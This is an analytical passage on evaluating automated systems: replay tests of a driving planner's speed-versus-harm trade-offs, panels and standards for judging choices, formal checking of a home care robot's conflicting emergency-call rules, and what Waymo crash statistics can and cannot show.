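The total in a replay test can hide the fact that one group suffers most of the harm. Suppose cyclists appear in 100 of the 1,000 invented cases and bear 16 of the 22 units of harm from hasty choices at 150 ms. Those choices then cause 0.16 units of harm per case with a cyclist and less than 0.01 per case without one. If a limit of 200 ms raised the total from 46 to 49 but halved the harm to cyclists, the designer could not choose a limit by comparing totals alone, and would have to judge whether protecting cyclists was worth 3 more units of harm overall.

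There is some evidence that faster settings shift errors towards particular people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the fast detector scored 18.1 on objects that were large in the image and 0.0 on small ones, which may be distant people or children. Weng and Yun found that smaller input images, which take less time to process, led their simulated car to run more red lights but hardly affected how well it kept to its lane. The extra risk falls largely on people crossing the road. Neither experiment measured harm to people, so an assessor would still have to measure it for the system in question.

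### What counts as a better choice

To fill in the harm column of the replay table, somebody has to judge which of two choices is better, and this is the hardest part of the test. The easiest standard to obtain is the choice the planner itself makes when given ten seconds, since it is available for every case. Li and colleagues did something similar for detection, using a slow detector's output in place of human labels, and found that it ranked other detectors almost exactly as human labels did. But they had human labels to check against. A planner that gives cyclists no weight will still give them none after ten seconds. Comparing its fast choices with its slower ones measures regret by the system's own standard and cannot show whether that standard is acceptable.

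A panel of experts can object to the standard itself. But its members may disagree, and knowing how a case ended can make the right choice seem more obvious than it was. Autili and colleagues add that even a written ethical requirement may have no single correct interpretation. The assessor can limit the panel to the information the system had at the time, collect each verdict separately and treat close votes as ties.

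A panel's time is also limited. Five people who each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 cases would need 250 hours in total. Judging only the 120 cases in which the choice changed at 50 ms would take them 30 hours. The assessor should add a random sample of unchanged cases, because the planner may make the same wrong choice at every time limit.

Another possible standard is a careful human driver, which fits the new UN requirement that automated cars drive at least as well as a competent human. Few people would object to this standard, but nobody can observe what such a driver would have done in a recorded case, so the assessor has to rely on a model or on opinions. The standard may also be too low for a machine. Liu and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.7 to 1.5 s. If a van could have avoided hitting a child by reacting in 0.3 s, it is a poor excuse that a careful human would have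 reacted too late.

Written rules give every assessor the same verdict, and software can check them. But the rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, and both problems can stay hidden until somebody looks for them systematically.

### Checking a care robot's rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write rules for a system and check the system against them. Engineers list what the system can detect and do, then write the rules together with lawyers, ethicists, users and others. Software checks the rules against one another, the engineers build them into the system, and more software checks a model of the system against the rules. If the system fails a stage and nobody can fix the problem, it should not go into use.

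The rules can include deadlines. For example, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home must call for help within two minutes if a smoke alarm sounds. If the person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

The checks found two faults in these rules. First, if the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Second, an unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the robot would never be allowed to make one within the required time. The revised rule applies the ban on calling only if the person is responsive, and shortens it to one minute.

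Calinescu and colleagues then checked a design in which the robot finished its current task before dealing with an emergency. The software produced a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and called for help five minutes later. Each step was permissible in itself, and the sequence would have passed a test that checked only whether the robot chose the right action.

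The software can prove that two rules are compatible, but people have to decide whether the compromise is a good one. As printed, the revised rule lets the robot call against a conscious person's wishes once a minute has passed, even if there is no fire. An exception for fires would have removed the conflict without weakening the right to refuse. The final check also applies only to a model of the robot, so it cannot show that the real robot will recognise a fall. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which describes enforcing such rules while a system operates, notes that they govern responses to particular conditions and do not determine the system's overall objectives.

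### What a crash rate can show

Results from real roads avoid many of the assumptions in a simulation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four US urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

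The main difficulty was that companies had to report scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. This method depends on what the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify such descriptions and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. The model wrongly dismissed 7.5 per cent of injury crashes because the description never mentioned the injury. Omissions on this scale would not reverse the result, because Waymo's crash rate would still be 62 per cent lower than the human rate if its true number of crashes were a fifth higher. Differences between the cities do not explain the result either, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67 per cent.

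Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang, whose analysis included other companies, estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

For some groups, the totals contain too few cases to show anything. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so they could be much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but at the human rate there would be only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about a third of the time. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle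 Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, in February 2026. Other companies mostly do not publish their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Teoh and colleagues warn that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than human drivers. Their human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people drive rather than how well they could. A crash rate also doesn't measure how a car distributes risk. Two fleets could have the same rate even if one protected its passengers by passing close to cyclists. The rate also leaves out harm that occurs without a crash, such as when a queue of stationary cars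 delays an ambulance.

According to Smart Cities Dive, the head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That data is the right way to judge how often the cars crash, but it doesn't show how well a car drove before a particular crash. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. This counts as one crash in the crash rate, whether the car braked as early as it could or should have been driving more slowly past the school. To find out, investigators have to reconstruct what the car detected, what it could still have done and when, as they did after the crash in Tempe.
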